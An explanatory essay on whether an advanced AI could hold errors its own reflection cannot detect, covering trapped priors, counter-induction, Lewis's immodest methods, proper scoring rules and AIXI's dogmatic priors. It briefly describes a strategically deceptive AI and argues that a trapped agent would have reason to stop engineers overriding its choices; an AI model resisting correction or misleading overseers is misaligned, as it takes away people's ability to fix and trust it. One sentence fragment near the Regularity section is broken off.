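# Whether an advanced AI could be trapped in errors that its own reflection cannot find

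## What it means for a reasoner to be trapped

An AI system is trapped in a mistaken belief when its way of checking its beliefs never reveals the mistake. Researchers disagree about whether this could happen to a highly capable system, and about how long it could last if it did. The question draws on probability theory, the philosophy of belief and a smaller literature about machines that can rewrite themselves. A system that has the wrong boiling point for ethanol can find the error by looking the figure up or heating some ethanol. An error is harder to find when it affects how the system decides which sources and measurements to trust.

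In a 2021 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a therapist who shuts a patient with a severe dog phobia in a room with a calm Rottweiler. The dog wags its tail, licks the patient's face or goes to sleep, but the patient comes out more afraid than before. Fear has distorted what the patient perceived, so that a bounce towards the hand looked like a lunge and a whine sounded like a growl. The patient then remembers each friendly dog as another narrow escape. Alexander calls this a "trapped prior". He thinks strong emotion makes it more likely, but that an emotionless program for assessing threats could have the same fault if it combined old beliefs with new evidence the way people do. He bases this claim on the structure of the reasoning and has not tested it on such a program.

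### The vocabulary

A reasoner's *foundations* are what it uses to judge everything else: its priors, its rules of inference, its standards of evidence, its model of itself and its basic premises about its situation. A *prior* is the probability it gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. A premise about its situation might be that its surroundings are simulated, which one Claude model kept insisting on in 2026.

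The philosopher R. M. Hare called something close to a foundation a "blik". In *Reply to Flew*, he imagines a lunatic who is convinced that all dons (Oxford's university teachers) want to murder him. His friends introduce him to one mild don after another, but he takes their cordiality for cunning. Hare says that the lunatic has an insane blik about dons and that everyone else has a sane one. A driver who trusts a car's steering relies on a view of steel that no finite number of safe journeys could establish, and a driver with the opposite view could keep it through any number of safe journeys. So the lunatic's trouble is that his view is wrong, not simply that observation doesn't settle it.

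*Reflection* is reasoning about one's own beliefs, methods or foundations. A *blind spot* is an error that a reasoner's reflection does not find. Many blind spots are temporary, and more thought or data reveals them. A reasoner is *trapped* when a blind spot persists despite more evidence and time to think, because the error distorts how the reasoner uses both.

The last term is *reflectively stable*, which describes a belief, method or value that the reasoner would keep after examining it by its own standards. For a machine that can edit its own code, the concrete test is which successors it would agree to build. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, an entry for the reference site Arbital, illustrates the idea with Gandhi and a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses the pill because he decides by his current values,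 and he doesn't want anybody killed. Stability doesn't count against a belief, since a reasoner with sound arithmetic would keep its arithmetic too.

An outside observer could mistake three other conditions for being trapped. One is ignorance. A Californian who doubts a friend's story about a polar bear on the road has a very low prior, but tracks, clumps of fur and photographs would change their mind.

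Deception is also different from being trapped. In his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, Yudkowsky warns that a strategically aware system can choose its visible outputs to mislead people about what it is. Such a system has the right answer but presents a different one. A trapped system sincerely believes its wrong answer, so there may be no correct belief behind its statements for an investigator to find.

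A reasoner can also have a stable but unusual goal. The standard example is a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would keep that goal through any amount of reflection. People have good reason to fear it, but it might be right about every matter of fact, which would leave no error for more evidence to correct.

### Bayes' rule, and how a reasoner fails to move

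Bayes' rule is the standard account of how belief should respond to evidence, and it makes the possible failures easy to locate. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The *Bayes factor* is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Prediction and Odds* (2022) uses the example of Marfan's syndrome, a genetic disease of connective tissue that affects 1 person in 15,000. Certain eye problems occur in 70% of people who have the disease and 7% of people who don't, so the Bayes factor is 10. Having those eye problems therefore raises a patient's odds of having the disease from about 1 to 15,000 to about 1 to 1,500, which means the patient still almost certainly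 doesn't have it.

Each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds again, provided that the pieces are independent of one another both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. Five newspapers that copied one witness count as one piece of evidence. Suppose a reasoner starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 and sees five independent pieces of evidence, each favouring the hypothesis 10 to 1. The odds rise to 1 to 100, 1 to 10, even, 10 to 1, and finally 100 to 1, a probability of about 99%. The table compares this reasoner with three others who see the same evidence.

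| Reasoner | Factor it applies to each piece | Odds at the start | Odds after five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the evidence correctly | 10 | 1 to 1,000 | 100 to 1 |
| Reads each piece as neutral | 1 | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 |
| Reads each piece as mildly hostile | 1/2 | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 32,000 |
| Starts at probability zero | 10 | 0 | 0 |

MIT's *Bayesian Updating* (2014) explains that a factor of 1 means the data provide no evidence either way. Hare's lunatic can assign a 1 where a 10 belongs without making any arithmetic error. He believes a cunning murderer would be exactly as cordial as a harmless don, so cordiality has a factor of 1 for him, whether he meets one cordial don or a thousand. His mistake is in the probabilities he starts with, and applying the rule correctly does not remove it. Napolitano's *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulations* (2021) treats this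 as a central feature of conspiracy theories, whose defenders find a way to dismiss whatever evidence is presented.

The hostile reader corresponds to the patient with a dog phobia, and in both cases the arithmetic does go wrong. The patient's fear counts twice, first as the prior and again by making the dog look frightening, which the patient then treats as new evidence. Alexander sees the same pattern in a 1979 experiment on capital punishment. Psychologists gave partisans two studies of about equal quality with opposite conclusions, and varied which study reached which conclusion across participants to cancel any remaining difference in quality. On a scale from −8 to 8, conservatives scored the study that favoured the death penalty at about +2 and the other at about −2. Liberals showed a slightly smaller gap in the other direction, and both groups reported being surer of their views than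 before. The experiment is good evidence that people can read mixed evidence as support for what they already think. But participants saw only two studies, so it doesn't show whether two hundred would have left their views unchanged.

The zero prior is the extreme case. Zero times any factor is zero, so no evidence can move this reasoner. Some philosophers therefore propose a norm called Regularity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states as the requirement that any credence (degree of belief) in a logically consistent proposition be greater than zero. The norm is harder to obey than it sounds. Someone who spreads credence evenly over every possible bias of a coin, from 0 to 1, gives probability zero to the coin being exactly fair, yet doesn't seem to have made a mistake.

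Regularity also does not guarantee learning. The encyclopedia credits the philosopher Rudolf Carnap with showing that some priors satisfy Regularity but never generalize from data. A reasoner with such a prior who sees a hundred black ravens in a row is no surer than before that the next raven will be black.

the more worrying failure of the two, since nobody could spot it by scanning the prior for zeros.

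### What goes on in a language model

Much of the evidence about real systems comes from *language models*. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next fragment is. Software picks a fragment, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The network consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it to predict an enormous quantity of text, using a procedure called gradient descent that adjusts the weights a little after each error.

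*Finetuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and experimenters can use it to plant a false belief. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task, some procedure scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, training reinforces bad reasoning that happens to reach a good answer.

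A *chain of thought* is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer or action. It is the closest thing to reflection that an outsider can read, although it may leave out things that shaped the answer. *Internal activations* are the numbers the network computes between input and output. Researchers can train a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict something from those numbers, such as whether the sentence the model is processing is true. A probe that works shows that the information is present. Researchers need a further experiment to test whether the model's answers depend on that information, such as altering the activations and checking whether the answers change.

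A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. "More evidence" can therefore mean more text in the conversation, which doesn't change the weights, or more training, which does. A model might keep an error despite every argument in a conversation, then lose it after a few hours of finetuning.

### Will a capable system repair its own foundations?

One position is that an advanced AI will find its errors because they make its plans fail. A system with a bad prior makes bad predictions, and the resulting failures give both the system and its developers a reason to find out why. In his list on the MIRI site, Yudkowsky writes that reality "hits back" at wrong predictions, and that if the mechanism that updates beliefs is itself broken, the prediction errors expose that too and gradient descent fixes it. His pessimism is about goals, which he thinks get no such correction.

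This side has mathematical arguments too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "merging-of-opinions" theorems, which show that under certain initial conditions two coherent reasoners must be certain that their credences will merge as shared evidence accumulates without limit. Critics answer that this certainty doesn't guarantee merging, and that merging may take too long to matter. Alexander suspects that even human priors are trapped only relative to the amount of evidence an ordinary person is likely to encounter, and an AI could encounter much more.

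The opposing view is that some foundations are reflectively stable even when they are wrong. Yudkowsky had also argued for this view, six years earlier. Trouble understanding general relativity should disappear as an AI improves itself, but a Bayesian reasoner wants its copies to have the same prior it has, or that prior updated on the evidence. Susceptibility to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger extracts money by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the cost, might survive in this way.

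A decision theory is a rule by which an agent chooses among acts. An agent that weighs only what its acts cause will, on reflection, rewrite itself to follow a somewhat different rule if it can. But that rule still differs from the one that an agent with another starting theory would keep, so the result of reflection depends on the theory the agent started with.

Belot (2013) presents a formal result about Bayesian agents that must decide whether a sequence of ones and zeros, revealed one digit at a time, encodes a rational number. For any such agent, a rich infinite family of sequences would keep it from converging to the truth. No Bayesian agent is therefore guaranteed to correct its errors on every sequence, though the result doesn't show how often such sequences occur in the world.

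Yudkowsky's two texts conflict less than they seem to. The 2022 argument covers errors that show up as failed predictions during training, but not priors about matters that no prediction ever tests. The errors it does cover are corrected by gradient descent changing the weights, not by the system's own reflection, so someone could accept the whole argument and still expect a deployed model with fixed weights to get stuck. Philosophy is also a hard case for optimists, because wrong answers there seldom lead to a visible failure. The researcher Wei Dai has long worried about capable AI that reasons badly about philosophy.

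A capable system might know about traps of this kind and look for them, perhaps by comparing its conclusions with those of systems that started from different assumptions. It would still have to judge what it found by its own standards. How much this limits the search depends on whether the error has spread to those standards.

*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) notes that problems of reflective stability were not obviously present in the language models of the time, so people disagreed about whether they had to be solved before intellectual work could be safely delegated to AI. The paper proposes a way the problems might appear later, with two risk factors, which are that a model steps back from its task to reconsider its priorities and that its preferences are unstable. It examines whether a model would stay aligned, so it bears only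 indirectly on false beliefs.

### Four questions

One can compare cases as different as a theorem about ideal agents and a chatbot with a planted belief by asking the same four questions about each: what the error is, what sustains it, what exposes it, and what ends it.

In a dog phobia, the error is a prior that dogs are dangerous and a habit of letting that prior determine what a dog appears to be doing. Panic sustains the error by turning each harmless meeting into a bad memory. Anyone else in the room can point out the error, and some patients recognize it themselves. They tell Alexander's imagined therapist that they know deep down the dog won't hurt them, but they panic anyway. Gradual exposure that never sets off the panic tends to end the phobia, starting with photographs of dogs, then a puppy in a cage, and finally the Rottweiler.

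## A rule of inference that approves of itself

A dog phobia distorts how a person weighs evidence about dogs but leaves their other reasoning intact. A faulty rule of inference does wider damage because a reasoner applies it to every subject, including how well the rule itself has worked. The standard example is *counter-induction*, which means expecting the future to differ from the past. A gambler does this on a small scale when he has lost all evening and keeps playing because he thinks a win must be due.

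The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* sets out the rule together with the argument by which it supports itself. Applied to sunrises, the argument runs like this:

1. The sun has risen every morning so far, so the counter-inductor predicts that it won't rise tomorrow.
2. The sun rises, and the counter-inductor honestly notes a failed prediction.
3. After a thousand mornings, the record holds a thousand failures and no successes.
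4. The counter-inductor asks whether to keep its rule, and consults the record. Counter-inductive predictions have always failed in the past. The future will differ from the past, so they will now start to succeed.

The record is accurate, and step 4 applies the rule correctly. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines asking beings who reason this way why they rely on something that never works. They reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!" Another thousand failures would only make the argument more convincing to them.

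In this crude form the rule contradicts itself. Most ravens people have seen were not white, so by this rule the next one should be white, but it should also be green, because most were not green either. A counter-inductor with sound deductive logic could notice the contradiction.

However, a consistent version exists. Yudkowsky describes an urn that has yielded three red balls and six white ones. If the urn's maker picked the chance of red at random between 0 and 1, the next ball has a 4/11 chance of being red. If the urn began with ten balls of each colour, seven of the remaining eleven are red, so the chance is 7/11 and it is correct to expect a change. Similarly, someone who thinks each sunrise depends on drawing a slip marked "Yes" from a barrel with a limited number of them can grow less confident of the sunrise every day without breaking any rule of probability.

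Yudkowsky specifies that the person is absolutely certain about the barrel. Suppose they instead give 99% to a barrel with ten "Yes" slips and ten "No" slips, and 1% to the sun rising every day regardless. By Bayes' rule, five sunrises raise that 1% to about 38%, and a sixth raises it to about 65%. So a reasoner that holds counter-induction as one hypothesis among others will soon come to favor an alternative. Counter-induction traps a reasoner that assigns the alternatives zero probability, or that uses it as the rule for judging hypotheses.

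### Ordinary induction supports itself too

Most people would answer the counter-inductor by pointing out that induction works, an argument that David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, recognized as circular. Predictions from experience assume that the future will resemble the past. The evidence for that assumption is that it has held so far, but this bears on tomorrow only if the assumption is true. The argument for induction therefore has the same shape as the sunrise argument. In both, a reasoner uses a rule to judge the rule's own record, and the result favors the rule.

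Philosophers have tried to show that this circle is harmless. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* credits Richard Braithwaite with distinguishing arguments that list their conclusion among their premises, which give no reason to believe it, from arguments that use a rule to show that the same rule is reliable. The second kind is less obviously worthless, and for the most basic rules there may be no alternative. Even deduction is in this position. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts p, accepts that p implies q, and still refuses to conclude q. Achilles gets it to accept more premises, but none helps, because the tortoise won't draw the inference.

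However, a counter-inductor can ask for the same leniency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a practice is innocent until proven guilty, and that counter-induction's long record of false conclusions proves its guilt. That is a good reason for anyone who already reasons inductively, but a counter-inductor would accept the record and deny that it counts against the rule. The philosopher Max Black hoped to avoid the circle with an endless tower of rules, in which the rules at each level justify the ones below. *The Problem of Induction*, a set of course notes from the University of Lisbon, gives Brian Skyrms's objection that a counter-inductor can build an equally tall tower.

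David Papineau concedes that the inductive argument for induction can't persuade a counter-inductor or a sceptic. He says it is "not supposed to do very much", and its defenders value it as a consistency check for people who already trust induction. Induction could fail this check, because if most inductive predictions had turned out false, an inductor who looked at that record would have to conclude that induction is unreliable. A counter-inductor would conclude that its own rule is unreliable only after a run of successes. An observer could therefore learn a good deal by asking a reasoner what record would make it give up its rule, although a counter-inductor would see nothing wrong with its own answer.

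### Lewis on immodest methods

David Lewis, in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), turned the problem into one with a mathematical answer. An inductive method, for Lewis, is any systematic way of using evidence to set degrees of belief. A person can use such a method to estimate any quantity, such as a racehorse's speed, by averaging its possible values, weighted by the probabilities the method gives them. The same procedure can be used to estimate the accuracy of the method itself and of its rivals. Lewis calls a method *immodest* if, by its own estimates, its accuracy is at least as high as that of every rival. He compares the person choosing a method to a shopper who finds that several consumer magazines have each ranked all the consumer magazines, which is no help until the shopper has decided which magazine to trust.

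An immodest method, meaning one that rates no rival as more accurate than itself, is not necessarily a good one. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who looks into her crystal ball to learn whether crystal-gazing is reliable and sees the answer "Yes". But a method that isn't immodest is defective, because anyone who trusts it and wants accuracy should switch to the rival it rates higher. Lewis concludes that immodesty is necessary for a good method but not sufficient.

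He then asked how many methods pass the test, using a family of methods that Carnap had devised. Each has a parameter λ (the Greek letter lambda) that measures its caution. To predict the next item, the method adds λ imaginary items to the observed sample, shares them equally among the k possible kinds, and takes the proportion in the enlarged sample. If s items are in the real sample and sᵢ of them are of kind i:

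probability that the next item is of kind i = (sᵢ + λ/k) / (s + λ)

Suppose there are two kinds of raven, black and not black, and a reasoner has seen a hundred black ones. With λ = 2, the probability that the next raven is black is 101/102, or about 99%. With λ = 1,000,000, it is 50.005%, so the reasoner has learned almost nothing from the hundred ravens. With λ = 0, it is 1, as it was after the first raven.

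Lewis measured accuracy by the average squared error of a method's estimates, and proved that exactly one λ-method is immodest on any given sample. When the sample is empty or contains only one kind of thing, that method is λ = 0, which yields certainty from little or no evidence. Although the proof had seemed to mean that self-approval could single out the right method, Lewis thought it plainly unreasonable to trust λ = 0 in these cases, and proposed changing the measure of accuracy, the family of methods, or both.

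Spielman (1972), in *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models*, replied that Lewis had made a conceptual error in setting up his equations. With the error corrected, he argued, all admissible λ-methods are immodest, and the test is "of no value" for choosing among them. Lewis (1974), in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, described the correction as ignoring how accurate a method would be in circumstances that the evidence has already ruled out. He reported Spielman's proof that, with this change, any λ-method is immodest on any evidence. So a reasoner who is 99% sure that the next raven will be black and one who has barely moved from 50% can each calculate that their own method is the best available.

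### The same result with a squared penalty

A short calculation shows why self-approval is so easy to get. Suppose a reasoner states a credence q in some proposition and pays a penalty equal to the squared distance from the truth, which is (1 − q)² if the proposition is true and q² if it is false. Statisticians call this the Brier score. A reasoner whose actual credence is p expects a penalty of

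p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The term p(1 − p) is the same whatever the reasoner states, and (p − q)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Every reasoner therefore expects a lower penalty from stating its own credence than from stating any other. The table gives the penalties three reasoners expect.

| Reasoner's own credence | Expected penalty for stating 0.01 | For stating 0.5 | For stating 0.7 |
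|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The reasoner at 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 from its own credence and 0.25 from a credence of 0.5. The reasoner at 0.5 expects 0.25 from its own credence and 0.29 from 0.7. They could agree on all of each other's algebra and still each prefer their own number. The reasoner at 0.01 expects by far the smallest penalty of the three. If the proposition is true, however, its penalty will be 0.98, compared with 0.25 for the reasoner at 0.5 and 0.09 for the reasoner at 0.7. A reasoner that is very sure expects a low penalty whether or not it is right.

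The result depends on squaring. If the penalty were the plain distance from the truth, a reasoner at 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 from stating 0.7 and only 0.30 from stating 1, so it would do best to exaggerate. Penalties that never reward misstating one's credence are called *strictly proper*. People who pay forecasters like them because they reward honesty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two derivations that single out the Brier score, and another that yields a wider class of strictly proper penalties. Adopting any strictly proper penalty guarantees that every reasoner with coherent credences will approve of itself, so the approval carries no information about which reasoner is right.

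*Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory* (2023) considers a stricter requirement, which compares a reasoner's credences with more alternatives than just other credences in the same propositions. The reasoner still uses its own credences to make the comparison.

### What self-examination can still do

The problem also affects the sources of belief that everyone relies on. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how anybody could show that sense perception is reliable. One could take a large sample of perceptual beliefs and count how many are true, but checking them requires more perception. To check someone's belief that there is a goldfinch outside the window, somebody has to look out of the window, look at a photograph, or read an instrument. Alston calls this *epistemic circularity*. The argument doesn't use the reliability of perception as a premise, but people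 have to assume it in practice to accept the premises.

Alston is fairly optimistic about the argument. Suppose a perceptual belief is reasonable simply because it arises from experience in the normal way and nothing important counts against it. Then the premises are reasonable before anyone has shown that perception is reliable, and the argument can make its conclusion reasonable too. It can't persuade someone who distrusts the senses, because that person won't accept the premises. It also can't satisfy someone who wants a justification for every premise, and for every premise of each justification, because that person will soon need the reliability of perception as a premise.

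This defence works only if perception is in fact reliable, and Alston later admitted that crystal-ball gazers could use the same conditional defence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes his admission and describes a case by Jonathan Vogel. A driver called Roxanne never checks her fuel gauge against anything else. She sees that it reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that gauge and tank agree. After many repetitions she concludes that the gauge is reliable. It is reliable, but she seems to have learned nothing about its reliability, because a gauge stuck at "full" would have given her the same perfect record.

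Foley argues in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* that nobody can give an assurance of their own reliability without begging the question. He describes one important kind of rationality as making oneself invulnerable to one's own intellectual criticism. First Things' *Irrationality and Intellectual Flaws* points out that, as Foley accepts, a brain in a vat could be rational in this sense while its opinions were massively unreliable. A consistent counter-inductor could presumably be rational in this sense too.

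Self-examination is still worthwhile because a method can fail it. Foley points out that a sceptic may assume, for the sake of argument, that our faculties are reliable, and then try to show that using them rigorously produces evidence that they are unreliable. A method that undermines itself in this way has a serious problem, as Lewis also thought, but a method that passes the test has met only a minimal requirement.

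Yudkowsky advises people to keep questioning their principles with all of their current mind, since they have no other, and to change any principle they find faulty. His example is people who lose their religious faith after noticing, while they still believe, that their prayers go unanswered. This depends on their being able to see an unanswered prayer as a disappointment, and a counter-inductor can't see a failed prediction that way.

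Yudkowsky also asks for a causal story about how a belief came to match the world. He imagines a sheet of paper with two sentences on it, one stating that everything on the sheet is true and the other that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The sentences support each other, but no causal process connects the ink with helium. He concedes that most randomly generated minds would probably be wrong even after they became self-consistent. He argues that human minds are different because natural selection produced them and would quickly have eliminated brains that expected the opposite of what usually happens.

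### Would training remove a counter-inductor?

The selection argument also applies to AI, with training in place of evolution. Suppose a language model predicted text counter-inductively. After thousands of stories in which "time" followed "once upon a", it would give "time" a very low probability. It would make errors like this in almost every sentence, and gradient descent would correct them, removing the rule early in training even if no argument could.

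This is a strong argument for any foundation where a worse version leads to worse scores. The argument is inductive, so a counter-inductor could accept the whole history of evolution and machine learning and conclude that selection, which has removed bad rules until now, will now start preserving them. That doesn't matter to a developer who reasons inductively and wants to know what training will produce.

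A more serious limitation is that selection rewards success only at the tasks a system has faced. Yudkowsky himself notes that evolution shaped the human brain for life on the savanna, not for mathematics, and Foley has qualms about treating evolution as assurance that our faculties are reliable overall. Selection treats two versions of a foundation equally if they lead to equal success at those tasks, even if one is badly wrong about something else.

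Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for an object that is either green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue. One reasoner expects later emeralds to be green, and another expects them to be grue, which means blue. Both make the same predictions about emeralds examined before the date, so they earn the same scores and selection can't separate them. A system could likewise extrapolate normally on everything that training scores and be a counter-inductor elsewhere.

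Training may still favour the ordinary rule, perhaps because it is simpler or because the network's design makes it easier to learn. But the scores would have been the same under either rule, so the reassurance depends on a fact about the learning procedure that somebody would have to establish separately. Feedback can also have gaps without an artificial date. Some priors lead an agent to avoid the observations that would test them, and a philosophical mistake may never affect a score. A developer who relies on selection to get a particular foundation right needs to be able to name a training task that would have gone worse if the foundation had been wrong.

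## An ideal learning agent with bad starting assumptions

A counter-inductor that only makes predictions sees the same evidence as everybody else, but an agent that acts also affects which evidence it receives. This gives a wrong prior another way to persist. The clearest results on this concern AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program could carry out its calculation exactly. But it has unlimited time to think, forgets nothing and applies Bayes' rule without mistakes. It also gives some prior probability to every environment that a computer could simulate, which matters because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. If an agent like this gets stuck in an error, a lack of intelligence is probably not the reason.

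AIXI deals with its environment in steps. At each step it takes an action *a* and receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*, which is a number. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give its rule for choosing the action at step *k* as a single formula, which is easier to read in two parts:

weight = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × weight

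AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also take the best action at every later step up to a final step *m*. It calculates this expectation over every possible sequence of observations and rewards, weighting each sequence by adding up the weights of all the programs that would produce it in response to the agent's actions. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much. AIXI learns by discarding programs that disagree with what it has already seen.

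AIXI's prior therefore favors short programs. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and choosing U amounts to choosing that language. For pure prediction, the choice matters little in the long run. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) notes that when the sequence is deterministic and computable, switching to another U changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. The paper then shows that no such guarantee holds for AIXI's actions.

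### A habit the agent never dares to break

Leike and Hutter start with any *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every possible history. The policy can be as bad as one likes, such as always doing nothing. They then describe an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever deviates, it gets zero reward forever, which they call "hell". Finally, they build a new prior, the *dogmatic prior*, which puts most of its weight on this environment and spreads the rest over the ordinary mixture. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the new prior is as universal as the old one.

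The theorem uses the *value* of a policy, which is the average reward the agent can expect from it, with distant rewards counting for less. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so values do too. Take any computable habit, any universal mixture and any number ε above zero. There is then a dogmatic prior under which the habitual action is the only optimal one, after every history that meets two conditions:

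- The agent has kept to the habit so far.
- The habit's value from that point on, calculated with the original mixture, is greater than ε.

Leike and Hutter give the feared environment a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture a weight of ε/2, which makes their shares 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, these are about 99% and 1%. As long as the agent keeps to the habit, the feared environment and the original mixture assign the same probability to everything it sees, so the Bayes factor between them is exactly 1 and the shares never change. Departing from the habit is worth nothing in the feared environment and at most 1 under the original mixture, so its expected value is below 0.01. Following the habit is worth more than that, so the agent keeps to it.

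A smaller example makes the trap easier to see. Suppose a habit yields 0.3 at every step, and departing from it would really yield 0.9 at every step. The agent gives weight *w* to the hypothesis that departing brings zero for ever, and weight 1 − *w* to the truth. It departs only if

(1 − w) × 0.9 > 0.3

which means only if *w* is below 2/3. The table shows what it does at several weights, and what it would do if the habit yielded only 0.05.

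| Weight w on the feared hypothesis | Expected value of departing | If the habit yields 0.3 | If the habit yields 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | departs | departs |
| 0.7 | 0.27 | stays | departs |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | stays | departs |
| 0.99 | 0.009 | stays | stays |

At *w* = 0.7, the agent receives its reward of 0.3, as both hypotheses predicted, so *w* is still 0.7 after a million steps. Hare's lunatic also learns nothing from a friendly don, but only because he has an odd view of how murderers behave. Anyone would have to agree that the agent's evidence is neutral, so the agent has not misread it. A single departure from its usual behavior would show which hypothesis is true.

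The agent keeps to its habit largely because the punishment it fears is permanent. Suppose instead that a bad departure lost the agent only one step's reward, after which it could return to its habit, and that each step counted 90% as much as the one before. The agent would then try departing unless *w* was above about 0.95, because it could act on what it learned. A belief that an experiment would be fatal is well protected from testing, since it also implies that the agent would not survive to use the result.

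Engineers could run the experiment instead by overriding the agent's choice for one step and making it depart from its habit. The agent would receive 0.9 where the feared hypothesis predicted 0, and it would drop that hypothesis at once. But at *w* = 0.9 it values a forced departure at 0.09 and its habit at 0.3, so it has a reason to stop the engineers and should be willing to give up a good deal of reward to do so.

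### What the result does to AIXI's claim to be optimal

Before 2015, the case for calling AIXI optimal rested partly on a proof that it is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property if the class of environments includes all computable ones. Wherever a policy first acts differently from another policy, some environment gives a reward of 1 forever for that action and 0 forever for any other, so the other policy does worse in that environment.

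AIXI also had the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed, which is a weighted average of an agent's value over all computable environments. AIXI gets the top score when the weights come from its own prior, so in Lewis's terms it is immodest. With other weights, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and for a suitable choice of U, an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence".

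In one example, the task is to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. A policy that gets every third bit right earns 1/3 on average. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior built around that policy will follow it and do worse than random guessing. The trap fails if the agent cares only about the next reward, because then no threat about the future can deter it from abandoning the policy. Bayesian agents also escape in a well-behaved class of environments where they can always return to an earlier state, provided they look further and further ahead as time passes.

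Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, so it is hard to rule out these bad priors on the grounds that nobody would choose them, even though Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind them are unnatural. One could require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program, but the dogmatic machine can pass this test. For ε = 0.01, it needs at most seven extra bits to simulate the standard machine. In the other direction, the program has to describe the standard machine, the habit and ε, and it can be short if the habit is simple. The test also requires choosing a standard machine, which again raises the question of which machines are natural.

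*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes that contain no environment that copies the whole mixture. Each environment gets a twin that behaves identically while the agent keeps to the habit but punishes any departure from it, and the prior favours the twins.

A much more ordinary prior can also stop an agent exploring. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second button giving 0 forever, and it values reward at each step 90% as much as reward at the step before. Trying the second button once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for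 never trying it, so it is worthwhile. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward is now 102/103, and another try is worth at most about 0.455. The agent therefore presses the first button from then on. If the second button starts giving rewards at step 150, the agent will never find out, and from that step it will get half the reward it could have had.

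Nothing in that prior looks dogmatic, and the agent is right to stop, given its beliefs. Leike and Hutter trace the general problem to discounting. An agent that gives near rewards more weight than distant ones has to start exploiting what it knows before it has explored enough to correct its prior. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but it isn't guaranteed to predict the consequences of actions it leaves untried.

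### Exploration and its price

The natural remedy is to make the agent explore more than it thinks worthwhile. *Thompson sampling*, a method from the 1930s, does this with very little machinery:

1. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, with a chance equal to its current probability.
2. It acts as if that hypothesis were true, for long enough to cover most of the future it cares about.
3. It updates its probabilities and picks again.

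In the example with the habit, an agent with *w* = 0.99 would pick the true hypothesis about once in a hundred rounds. In that round it would depart from the habit, receive a reward of 0.9 and stop expecting a bad outcome from departing.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that this works very generally. As long as the agent's prior gives the true environment some weight, however small, the expected gap in value between the agent's policy and the best policy shrinks to zero. The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, however. With *w* at 0.999999, the agent in the example would wait a million rounds on average before its first departure.

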